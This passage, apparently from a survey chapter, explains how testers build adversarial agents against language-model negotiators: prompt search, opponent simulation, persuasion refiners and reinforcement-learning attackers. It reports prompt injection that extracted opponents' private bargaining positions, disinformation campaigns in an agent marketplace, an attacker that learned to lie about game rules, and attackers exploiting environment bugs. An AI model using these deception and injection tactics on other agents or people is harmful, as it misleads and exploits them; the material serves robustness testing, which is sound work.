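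A test on 20 games is still a weak filter. If there are no draws and the adversary wins half its games, a revised prompt that is no better or worse than the old one will still win at least two more games out of 20 about 32% of the time. Requiring the same margin on a second, independent set of 20 games reduces this to 10%, so a loop that tests 20 useless revisions will accept about two. These do little harm by themselves, but later revisions build on them. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Beyond Static Evaluation* when evolving programs instead of prompts, and replaced scores from a few games with larger evaluations.

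### Six attacks on a marketplace

Researchers can also revise a prompt themselves. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, developed six versions of an adversarial prompt, each drawing on the failures of the previous version.

The targets were 18 agents that ran on the model DeepSeek-V3 and bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good and benefited only from the other two. An agent could defect by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. If both partners handed a trade over to the market's mediator, neither could defect. Four hostile agents entered at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151. In the comparison run, these were simple programs that always defected. In the other runs, they ran on DeepSeek-V3 with one of the six prompts.

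| Prompt | Main tactic | Honest agents' total utility | Change from simple defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Programmed defection | 1,556 | |
| Version 1 | Basic sabotage | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | Generic disinformation | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | Disinformation based on real trades | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4 | Attacks on well-connected agents | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5 | Lies to both sides of a trading pair | 1,519 | −2.4% |
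| Version 6 | Insinuations and bait offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

The hostile agents in version 6 cited real trades that the honest agents could check, and added claims about motives that were impossible to verify. For example, they might write that a trading partner had dealt fairly but was saving its best rates for somebody else. They sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 trade proposals meant to waste the honest agents' goods and attention. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367. Honest agents still made a profit in every round.

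The 13.3% loss understates the effect in one respect, because it includes the first 50 rounds, when no attackers were present. If those rounds went as they did in the comparison run, the loss over the remaining 150 was about 17%. The loss is also measured against a market already under attack by simple defectors.

A larger problem is that Ng and Shen ran each version only once. Version 1 changed the result slightly more than version 6 did, but in the wrong direction. Ng and Shen attribute this to extra trade from the clumsy saboteurs, which may be right, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result. The changes for the first five versions have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and version 6 is only about 1.6 standard deviations below their average. The drop in honest trades supports the idea that version 6 did real damage, but the size of the damage will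 remain uncertain until somebody repeats the runs.

### A prompt search by 278 people

In the negotiation competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, the contestants were the proposers. The paper reports 278 participants, 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations, up from 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations in an earlier version. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the paper has since appeared in PNAS.

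The contestants went through much the same loop as an automatic search. They wrote prompts, watched their agents bargain over a used lamp in a test environment, and submitted the prompts for a preliminary round about a used table. After seeing the results, they had five days to experiment before the final. During those days, the test environment also included a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant, and the organisers warned contestants not to fit their prompts too closely to the details of either practice scenario. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

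One of the entries that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means sending text that the receiving model mistakes for instructions. Its messages got opposing agents to reveal their private bargaining positions. When an opponent later offered worse terms than it had revealed, the entry asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question from a popular negotiation handbook, and the opponent often reconsidered. This may or may not count as an exploit of the opponent's play. The entry ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which counted toward the overall ranking, so it did not win.

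Ruthlessness without a trick of this kind did badly. MIT Sloan describes an entry whose prompt called for winning by ruthless tactics regardless of fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Across the competition, agents with warmer prompts reached agreements more often and claimed more value on average, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. An adversary in this kind of bargaining therefore has to press for better terms without losing the deal.

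The competition is weaker evidence of how badly any one agent can lose, because contestants wrote prompts to do well against a field of unknown opponents rather than tuning them against a single fixed target. Satisfaction also counted towards the prizes, so contestants had a reason to hold back. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist the same injection. Still, people found a way to extract private information that is quite different from the tones of voice in the fruit-trading game.

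### Choosing each message by simulation

For message search, the adversary needs some way of predicting the target's replies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, used a second language model that reads the record of past negotiations and plays the part of the opponent. At each of its turns, the adversary then does the following:

1. It brainstorms N different strategies and drafts a message for each.
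2. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the negotiation, writing its own later messages in the ordinary way and taking the other side's from the opponent model.
3. It calculates the payoff at the end of each simulation.
4. It sends the draft with the highest simulated payoff and waits for the real reply.

This takes many calls to a language model. Suppose a negotiation lasts ten turns and the adversary moves second, on turns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. With five drafts per turn, it makes 5 × 5 = 25 calls to write them. The simulations must fill in the 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 turns that remain, which takes 5 × 20 = 100 calls. The total is 125, plus the brainstorming, where an ordinary agent would make five. In general, the number of calls for an adversary that moves second is

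N × H² / 4

where H is the (even) number of turns. Doubling the number of drafts doubles the cost, but doubling the length of the negotiation quadruples it. The calls for different drafts can run at the same time, so the delay grows much less than the bill.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in two bargaining games. In one, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, so there are 20 to divide. In the other, two players exchange resources that they value differently. The opponents were language agents that remembered earlier negotiations, so each series counts as one long game. For an adversary running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, these were the average gains over an agent without search, on the paper's reward scale, and the tokens used:

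| Drafts per turn | Gain in reward | Tokens, compared with no search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 ± 3.9 | 6 times |
| 4 | 12.1 ± 5.9 | 11 times |
| 6 | 12.9 ± 3.5 | 22 times |
| 8 | 11.6 ± 3.1 | 26 times |
| 10 | 12.7 ± 5.4 | 29 times |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first four drafts, though with Llama 3.3 the gain kept rising slowly, from 8.8 with four drafts to 14.6 with ten. Token counts rose less than the formula implies, presumably because many negotiations ended early.

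Substitutes that used less computation were less reliable. Liu and colleagues had the model imagine all the drafts and their consequences in one long answer. When an adversary running on Claude Sonnet 4 played the buyer, this gained 0.04 ± 2.05, compared with 3.02 ± 1.51 for the full method. In the resource game, when the adversary moved second, it did 11 points worse than no search. Asking a model to pick the best draft without simulation came closer to the full method. With Qwen3 as the seller, it gained 18.1, compared with 18.5 for full simulation, but as the buyer it gained only 4.1, compared with 10.0.

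The adversary can also improve its own later moves in the simulation by choosing them with a nested search. With enough levels of nesting, this would converge to the best response to the opponent model, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels.

### Errors in the simulated target

A best response to the opponent model may be a poor response to the target. Liu and colleagues bound the error in a policy's simulated value using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the opponent model's distribution of replies is within ε of the target's at each turn, the simulated value of any policy differs from its value against the target by at most the sum of the ε's over the target's remaining turns.

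They also state that the best policy against the opponent model falls short of the true best response by at most the same sum. The correct bound appears to be twice as large, because the simulation can underestimate one policy's payoff while overestimating another's. Suppose two offers are worth 1 each if the target accepts, and the target accepts the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If the opponent model predicts 0.5 for both, its error is 0.1 on each. The adversary may then choose the second offer and lose 0.2 in expected payoff. With five target turns and an error of 0.1 at each, the doubled bound is 1, which is the whole range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, the errors were small enough for the search to help, and the opponent model ranked the drafts more accurately as the record of past negotiations grew.

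Unlike Liu and colleagues' negotiators, a tester can run simulations with the target itself. Most language models receive the whole conversation with each request, so the tester can send the same conversation with five different last messages and see how the target replies to each. This removes the error in the opponent model. But if the simulated target had the real target's secret reserve price, its replies would reveal that price, so the tester has to draw a new reserve price for each simulation from those that are still plausible given the conversation so far.

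### Training a model to improve the messages

Another way to reduce the amount of searching is to search only during training and have a model learn from the results. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Stackelberg Speaker* for games such as Werewolf, in which a few players with a secret role try to avoid discovery while the others discuss whom to vote out. They model the discussion as a Stackelberg game, where a leader moves first and chooses its move by anticipating the follower's response. The current speaker is the leader and the next speaker is the follower.

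A commercial language model first lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. It then drafts a statement. A smaller model, the refiner, rewrites the draft in eight ways, and a frozen 72-billion-parameter model that stands in for the next player gives each version a score:

score = sum of log P(wanted reply) − sum of log P(unwanted reply)

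Training raises the probability of versions that score above the average of their group of eight. The stand-in is needed because the probabilities of the commercial models that play the game are not available. Its score also depends on the next player's secret role, which is legitimate because the refiner is not given that role when it plays.

The refiner is an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 speaking turns per game, which took about 50 hours on four A800 graphics processors. During play it rewrites each statement once, which adds one model call instead of dozens.

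They then played 500 matches of each game, drawing every player at random from a pool of agents. ReAct below is a simple agent that reasons in writing before it acts, and the other three are stronger agents from earlier research.

| Game | Agent | Win rate alone | Win rate with refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | ReAct | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| Werewolf | LSPO | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon | ReAct | 48.7% | 56.4% |
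| Avalon | Strategist | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | ReAct | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | RL-ins. | 48.5% | 51.5% |

In Werewolf, with seven players and six kinds of agent, each kind played about 580 times, so each win rate has a standard error of at least 2 points. Some of the differences would be unconvincing alone, but all six have the same sign. The effect was much larger when a whole team used the refiner. Villagers running ReAct won 18% of 50 matches against werewolves running ReAct, and 52% when the refiner rewrote their statements. Almost all of this gain came from pursuing wanted replies, since villagers still won 18% with a refiner trained only to prevent unwanted ones.

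The refiner also worked with GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B, which had not produced any of its training data. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents, and LSPO received 0.39 votes per game from the human player with the refiner, compared with 0.54 without it. These results suggest that the refiner learned something about persuasion in general, not just the habits of one model.

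This generality has drawbacks for a tester with a single target. The refiner learned to influence a stand-in rather than the target, and it was trained to affect only the next reply, while winning may depend on a vote several turns later. Training also made the statements longer, which may help in a game but could also mean that the stand-in simply responds to length.

### What the adversary's model can and will do

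Testing an instruction is useful only if the model follows it. Gemp and colleagues asked a language model to read messages and guess which instruction had produced them. In fruit trading, it recognised "calm" 69% of the time and "assertive" 58%, but "submissive" only 17%, about half the rate of random guessing among the three tones. Either the model writing the messages failed to sound submissive or the model reading them failed to notice, and in both cases a test of "submissive" mostly measures something else. In debates, the reading model recognised the style of argument in 75% of messages from the smaller version of PaLM 2, but only 47% from the larger version.

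The proposer also has to be capable. *Agents of Change* (2025) describes agents that rewrote their own strategic prompts between games of Settlers of Catan, a board game of building and trading. Claude 3.7 developed detailed plans for where to build and how to respond to opponents, while a weaker model from Mistral struggled to improve its prompts meaningfully. Current models are far stronger than either, but the results still depend on which model is used, and a tester who uses a weak one may conclude that a fragile target is robust.

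An instruction may also score low because the adversary model doesn't carry it out properly, even if the target is vulnerable to it. Companies train many models to avoid deception, so a model told to lie about its hand may refuse or lie unconvincingly. The tester can check for this by reading a sample of transcripts for each low-scoring instruction, and can repeat the search with a different adversary model.

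A search that keeps whatever earns the most could arrive at deceptive instructions even if nobody asks the proposer for dishonest tactics. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, a language model made simple changes to agents' prompts, and the market determined which agents survived. The prompts evolved towards undesirable behaviour, although nobody had specified an objective or told the agents that they were under selection.

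### Why the search stays near familiar tactics

The proposer draws on human writing about negotiation and games, so it tends to suggest things that people already do. In the fruit-trading game, three rounds of search produced three more moods. Drafts of a single message vary even less. When Liu and colleagues drew five drafts independently from the same model instead of brainstorming strategies first, the drafts were more alike, and in some settings most of the benefit of the search disappeared. The gain fell from 10.0 to 1.6 with Qwen3 as the buyer, and a gain of 14.7 became a loss of 1.3 with Llama 3.3 as the seller. In other settings it made little difference. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the seller, for example, the gain was 2.8 either way.

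One remedy is brainstorming. Another, suggested by Gemp and colleagues, is to ask the proposer for new kinds of instruction before asking for the instructions themselves. After tones of voice, for example, the proposer might move on to the order in which to raise the issues or which facts to reveal. A tester can also start the search from tactics people have found, such as those in the negotiation competition.

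No remedy of this sort protects against every opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that for any negotiator, there is an opponent against which it does almost as badly as possible. This opponent accepts a reasonable offer only if it comes with the one message the negotiator is least likely to send, and otherwise ends the negotiation. A best response sends that message at once and takes the entire surplus. If there are M possible messages, the negotiator gets at most 1/M of that surplus, and M is extremely large for free text.

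A target like this would defeat both prompt search and message search. Every instruction scores zero until one happens to produce the right words, so the proposer can't tell which instructions are closer to working. Few language agents are likely to have a password by accident, but the same problem arises with any weakness that only an exact and unusual sequence of messages can trigger. The search works best on weaknesses that a clumsy first attempt can partly exploit, such as a tendency to believe claims about motives, because small improvements then raise the score.

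## How is an attacker model trained against the agent by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the attacker model plays complete games against the target agent, and a training program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make whatever it wrote in its higher-scoring games more likely. The attacker can therefore find tactics that nobody has thought of. Prompt search does not change the model's weights, so it can only find tactics that the model will carry out when somebody describes them. Researchers had already trained attackers by reinforcement learning against programs that play Go, chess and Liar's Poker, but those attackers chose from a list of legal moves, whereas an attacker facing a language agent can write any message as its move.

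### The training loop

The tester puts the frozen target agent inside the environment, which is the software that deals the cards, passes on the messages and calculates the payoffs. The following steps then repeat, typically for between 50 and a few hundred updates:

1. The attacker plays a batch of complete games against the target, drawing its words at random from its own probabilities.
2. The environment calculates the attacker's payoff in each game.
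3. The training program compares each payoff with those of similar games. The difference is the game's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the attacker's weights so that tokens from games with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from games with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The program discards the batch, and the updated attacker plays new games.

Step 4 is a policy-gradient update. In its simplest form,

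change in weights ∝ sum over the attacker's tokens of advantage × ∇ log p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability the attacker assigned to the token at that point in the conversation, and ∇ log p(token) is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. Every token in a message gets the same advantage, because we can't tell from the payoff which words made the difference. If a winning message opens with a pleasantry and continues with a lie, the update makes both more likely. The effect on the pleasantry averages out only over many games, because it also appears in messages that fail.

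The sum leaves out the target's tokens, which is why the method needs neither the target's weights nor its token probabilities.

Most testers do not retrain the whole attacker. Piche and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and add a small trainable correction to a weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million entries, a correction of rank 32, the rank they chose, has 2 × 4,000 × 32 = 256,000 trainable entries, or 1.6% as many. They also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities, which helps keep the messages readable but discourages tactics that the original model would hardly ever produce.

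The attacker's reward usually comes almost entirely from its payoff in the game. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 to sell to two OpenAI models. They chose not to reward individual messages, because that requires a judge or a rule about concessions, and either would build in someone's idea of good bargaining. The sellers received a reward between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and −0.3 for no deal, with small deductions for malformed messages and long negotiations. The drawback is that the attacker gets a single number for a conversation that may contain thousands of tokens.

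### Comparing games with the same deal

A payoff is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the coin game of Piche and colleagues, a player who holds the winning hand in all ten rounds can earn up to 1,000 points, while one who never holds it can earn at most 100. An attacker trained on raw payoffs would therefore be rewarded mostly for lucky hands.

Piche and colleagues therefore start several games from the same random seed, which makes the hands identical, and compare these games only with one another. In a group of K games, the advantage of game k is

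A_k = G_k − (sum of the other games' returns) / (K − 1)

where G is the return, the attacker's total payoff with later rounds slightly discounted. Suppose four games with the same hands have returns of 10, 4, 4 and 2:

| Game | Return | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.33 | −1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.00 | −4.00 |

The update makes the attacker's messages in game 1 more likely and its messages in the other three less likely, especially those in game 4. The advantages always add up to zero. If luckier hands had raised all four returns by 100, the advantages would have been the same.

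In a game of several rounds, the program calculates the advantage separately for each round and counts only the payoffs from that round onwards, since a message can't affect earlier ones. Piche and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96, so a payoff five rounds later counts for 82% of its value.

The comparison is only approximate. The hands are the same across the group, but the conversations soon differ, so the attacker may enter round five on good terms in one game and mid-quarrel in another. The target also samples its words at random. Replaying each situation several times would be more exact, but every turn creates a new situation, so the number of replays quickly becomes impractical, whereas grouping by seed requires no extra games.

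Piche and colleagues measured how much the grouping helps, but they were training cooperative agents rather than attackers. The agents averaged 41.3 points a round with the grouping and 27.0 without it, because learning without it stalled near the starting policy.

An attacker that plays both seats also needs its payoffs compared with a separate average for each seat, because one seat may be better than the other. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play simple games against themselves. Without separate averages, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within about 200 updates, and they answered with only a move, such as "bet".

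### An attacker that learned to lie

Piche and colleagues call their coin game Trust-and-Split. Two players play ten rounds and take turns writing first. After each round, each player sees the other's hand and request, and so learns whether the other lied about their hand before the next round. If both players always ask for all ten coins, each averages 27.5 points a round. If they are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50. A player who took every coin in every round would average 55.

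The attacker, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, did poorly at first against GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 updates of 64 games each, or about 3,200 games, the attacker began to exploit the target, and the gap between their payoffs kept widening. These results are averaged over three training runs with different seeds.

The attacker learned, for example, to falsely claim that scissors beat rock, and the target accepted this even though the rules of rock, paper, scissors are common knowledge. The target used its reasoning to do arithmetic and did not consider whether the opponent might be deceiving it. Higher reasoning effort might have changed that, but Piche and colleagues did not test it, so the result applies to GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

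Compared with a round in which both players ask for everything, a completely successful lie leaves the attacker only 5 points better off and the target 50 points worse off, even though the training never rewarded the attacker for harming the target.

Piche and colleagues repeated the experiment against GPT-5 nano, again at low reasoning effort. The attacker began exploiting the model after about 150 updates, and again misstated which hand wins. The two attackers learned the same lie, which suggests that this weakness is not limited to one model. However, both targets come from OpenAI, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run.

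| Frozen target | Training runs | What the attacker learned | Computing per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | Exploitation, from about update 50 | 56 hours on one H100 processor |
| GPT-5 nano | 1 | Exploitation, from about update 150 | 56 hours on one H100, plus about $300 in API charges |
| Advantage Alignment agents | 8 | Cooperation | 12 hours on one H100 |

The payoffs in these experiments are measured on the training games, which is less of a problem than it would be in prompt search. If every batch uses newly drawn hands, the attacker plays each batch before learning from it, so the batch's average payoff is an unbiased estimate of the attacker's expected payoff at that point in training. If the tester reports the best point on the training curve, however, the winner's curse biases the estimate upward.

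### Targets that retaliate

The Advantage Alignment agents in the table are also versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but Piche and colleagues trained them to cooperate without letting others take advantage of them. Advantage Alignment, an earlier method for small neural networks, changes the advantage that the training program assigns to an agent's message at turn t:

own advantage at t + β × γ × opponent's advantage at t × (discounted sum of own earlier advantages)

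where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has recently done better than usual, the sum is positive, and the extra term favours messages that benefit the opponent. If it has recently done badly, the sum is negative, and the term favours messages that hurt the opponent. The result resembles tit-for-tat. In one game, an agent retaliated in round 7 after its opponent had made a greedy request, and it went back to cooperating in round 9 once the opponent did.

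When Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained new attackers against them, the attackers could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead, because retaliation could lose them more points than asking for all the coins gained. With a losing hand, an attacker that asks for all ten coins gains at most 5 points against an opponent that does the same. If the agent retaliates in the next round and the attacker then has the winning hand, the attacker gets 50 points instead of 100. A perfect attacker would still ask for all ten coins in the last round if it knew which round was last, because the agent could not punish it afterwards.

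The agents are not completely safe. In games against greedy opponents that had trained separately, they averaged 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0. The new attackers were also 7-billion-parameter models trained with the same method as the attacker that beat GPT-OSS-120B, and a larger attacker might find a weakness they missed. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, and they point out that defining one for a general-sum game is not straightforward.

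### A buyer trained against one seller

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer by having it bargain with one fixed seller. They wanted to produce a good negotiator rather than test a target, but a tester would train an attacker the same way. The buyer and seller both started as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a model with 30 billion parameters.

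They bargained over products from a record of Amazon prices, 802 of them for training and 128 for testing. The buyer knew its budget, the seller knew its cost, and each could send up to six messages. A deal earned the buyer

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. No deal earned 0, and an offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. Some budgets were below the seller's cost, and in those cases the buyer's best option was to walk away. Each update used eight negotiations for each of 64 products, so the 60 updates took 30,720 negotiations.

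Training changed how the buyer negotiated for a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, heard a counteroffer of $60, announced that $56 was its maximum, and paid $56, so its reward was 0. The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller replied that it could not go below $30, which was already close to its cost, and after one more exchange the buyer paid $30, for a reward of (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79.

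The buyer improved unevenly. In the first 12 updates, it learned to open with lower and lower offers. Between updates 12 and 20, the offers were so low that the seller often walked away, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and the deal rate recovered. After update 30, it lowered them again but still made a deal in about 90% of the cases where one was possible. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this last phase to more sophisticated persuasion. That is plausible, but they measured prices, deals and conversation length, and better-timed concessions could produce the same figures. A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the buyer's offers and replacing its words with neutral ones.

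Liu, Chen and colleagues then tested the buyer on the 128 new products. They also added a paragraph to the seller's prompt that told it to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer, and finally replaced the seller with GPT-5.4. These are the average rewards, with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort as the comparison buyer:

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Same seller as in training | 0.766 | 0.402 |
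| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.408 | 0.182 |

The paper reports lower values for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers in the main text than in an appendix. The trained buyer does better than GPT-5.4 on both sets of values.

One extra paragraph in the seller's prompt reduced the trained buyer's reward from 0.766 to 0.117. Much of this drop occurred because the seller now refused almost every offer, which made it hard for any buyer to exploit. GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing from it. The trained buyer still closed 40% of possible deals with this seller, compared with less than 7% for GPT-5.4. It also kept its lead over GPT-5.4 when switched to a seller it had never met, so it seems to have learned a good deal about bargaining in general as well as the habits of one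 seller. However, 0.117 is only a lower bound on what an opponent could win from the unyielding seller, because an attacker trained against that seller might win more.

The experiment also cannot reveal one kind of weakness. If the seller offered to sell below its cost, the surrounding software blocked the offer so that the buyer could not profit from what the paper calls hallucinated concessions. This makes sense for teaching a model to bargain, but being talked into selling at a loss is a serious flaw in a seller. A tester who wants to find that flaw must leave the software out, unless it will also protect the agent in real use.

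### When every game ends the same way

If the attacker loses every game in a group, all the games have the same return, so every advantage is zero and the attacker's weights don't change. It can start learning only once it happens to try something that works better.

If one game in 1,000 contains a successful exploit, a batch of 64 games contains at least one about 6% of the time, so the attacker's first useful example comes after 16 updates on average. If the exploit occurs once in a million games, the average rises to about 16,000 updates. An opponent that gives in only to a secret password, like the one in the proof about negotiators, is therefore as safe from reinforcement learning as from prompt search.

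Tabacof and Joglekar explain their results by supposing that reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among strategies a model already produces, so a model with a wider repertoire has more to gain. Their larger models gained more when all four sizes used the same learning rate, but they also used more computing power, and the two smallest models had a different design.

Testers can make the first success more likely in several ways:

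- They can choose a game with graded payoffs. Trust-and-Split pays out every round in proportion to the players' requests, so even a slightly better message tends to raise the return.
- They can show the attacker examples before it starts to play. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), two Qwen3 models first went through supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, and then through reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent.
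- They can start from the best instructions that a prompt search has found, and let reinforcement learning improve on them.

Learning can also stall later in training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, studied this in three language games, including one in which each player must trick the other into saying a secret word. Their models trained by playing against themselves. After a brief period of exploration, nearly every game began to end the same way, so the advantages fell towards zero and learning stopped. In a trading game, the training reward rose and the games grew longer, but the model's win rate against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, fell. An attacker that trains against the frozen target avoids this last problem, because its training reward comes from the opponent the tester cares about.

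To detect a stall, Wang, Luo and colleagues measure how varied the outcomes are:

match entropy = −(1 / log 3) × sum of p × log p

where p is in turn the share of wins, draws and losses. The measure is 1 if all three are equally common and 0 if every game ends alike. With 1% wins and 99% losses it is 0.05. Their program also keeps a fast and a slow running average of the payoffs. If the two agree and the entropy is low, learning has probably stalled, and the program changes the payoff with which it compares each game. It compares the most common outcome with the best average the model has ever had, and any rare outcome with the worst.

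Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and a model that once averaged −0.2 now loses almost every game. Normally a loss would have an advantage of about zero. Comparing it with the earlier average instead gives an advantage of −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8, so the update pushes the model away from its current play. With Qwen3-4B, this method raised the average win rate in the trading game to 32%, compared with 21% for the best alternative. The gains in the other two games were 6 and 11 percentage points.

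Wang, Luo and colleagues did not try this correction against a frozen target, where it would need a change. An attacker that wins every game also has a match entropy of zero, even though it has succeeded. Under their rule, an occasional loss would no longer count against it, so it could drift away from a winning tactic. A tester should apply the correction only while the attacker is losing.

### A flat curve with two possible causes

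If the attacker's payoff stays flat, it may have settled on a poor tactic, or training may have barely changed it. Tabacof and Joglekar ran into the second problem. Their smallest seller, with 2.3 billion parameters, gained only 0.001 after 104 updates at the learning rate they used for all sizes. According to the training logs, its word probabilities had barely moved from the original model's, and its choice of words was as varied as before. With the learning rate tripled, it gained 0.037 in 56 updates. The higher rate also raised the 4.5-billion-parameter seller's gain from 0.023 to 0.089.

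If this had been a test of the buyers, the first run would have suggested that a small model could not exploit them. A tester should therefore check the logs before drawing conclusions from a failed attack. If the attacker's probabilities have barely changed, the optimisation gap may be large, and training again with a higher learning rate is an easy way to find out.

### One tactic, one target

Raising the learning rate further caused other problems. At ten times the original rate, 53% of the smallest seller's messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16% before training, and nearly 92% contained stray brackets from the code that recorded its offers. Some messages had unfilled blanks, such as one for the seller's specialty. In negotiations that failed, the seller repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns.

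Yet this seller's average score against the test buyers was 0.050 higher than before training. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini and tested them on two other buyers. This seller gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as the training buyers, but nothing against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.012, with a margin of error of about 0.03). It had apparently learned to exploit something the OpenAI models have in common, though the difference could also be specific to these two models, since there was only one test buyer from each company.

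An adversary built for testing is supposed to fit its target, so overfitting to one opponent is not necessarily a fault, as it would be in a general negotiator. The best response may well be a single tactic used repeatedly. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% after 16 updates to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. A tester would count the training as a success, but they count it as a failure because the model exploited the opponent's fixed habits and its reasoning on other tasks improved less than with self-play.

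Overfitting does harm a test if the attacker trained against a stand-in or an older version of the target. An attacker can also overfit to the scenarios instead of the opponent. Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car negotiations out of the training. Only two of the eight sellers trained at the original or tripled rate had gains clearly above zero in those negotiations. The sample was small, so the others may also have improved, but a test on familiar scenarios alone would not have revealed the difference.

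An attacker that collapses onto one tactic also stops trying others, including any that would earn more reward, so one training run tends to uncover only one weakness. After fixing it, a developer has to train a new attacker against the repaired agent to look for others.

The attacker may also learn to exploit a bug in the software instead of a weakness in the target. In the training environment of Tabacof and Joglekar, a seller could attach new terms when accepting an offer, and the software applied them before closing the deal, even though the buyer had never proposed them. The test environment ignored such additions, but trained sellers kept making them. Untrained sellers added terms to at most 5% of closing acceptances, while the smallest seller trained at the highest learning rate did so in 56%. If the test environment had contained the same bug, the seller's score would have included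 winnings from it. Reading transcripts is the simplest way to catch this, because illegal and legal gains look the same in the payoffs.

### Runs that fail

Reinforcement learning can give very different results between random seeds. Of the eight Advantage Alignment agents that Piche and colleagues trained for Trust-and-Split, two became greedy instead of cooperative. In the failed runs, the probabilities recorded when the model wrote its messages came to differ from those the training program calculated for the same messages. Generation and training usually run on different software. The mismatch led to bad updates, and the models' language deteriorated until they could no longer follow the required format.

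If a quarter of attacker runs failed, a tester with a single run would miss an exploit a quarter of the time. Three independent runs would all fail only 1.6% of the time. But extra runs do not help if a shared cause makes them all fail. When Piche and colleagues applied their Qwen settings to Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down after about 400 updates and produced malformed text. In that case the tester has to change the settings or the attacker's model.

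A run can also get worse after a good start. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's 12-billion-parameter sellers did best in validation after 32 updates and then declined, but they had decided in advance to evaluate it at update 56. Because the adapters are small, a tester can easily save the attacker every few updates and play the fresh games with the strongest version instead of the last one.

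## Can a language model write the exploiting strategy itself?

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning stores its strategy in its weights, which are hard to interpret. A language model can instead write a code strategy, a program that plays without calling the model again. A tester can read the program to see which pattern in the target's play it exploits.

### Writing, scoring and revising

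The procedure resembles prompt search, with code in place of instructions:

1. The tester gives the model the rules, the interface (what the program will receive and what it may return) and some evidence about the target, such as records of its games.
2. The model writes a program.
3. Ordinary software plays the program against the target and averages the payoffs.
4. The model sees its program and the score, and rewrites all or part of it.
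5. When the budget runs out, the best program plays fresh games.

The program's interface to the game can be very small. In Hennes and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors prompt, the program receives only the two moves of the previous round, so it has to store anything older itself. In their poker games, it receives its own card, the shared card, the betting so far and the legal actions. A separate function passes it the result of each hand, so it can learn about its opponent during the match.

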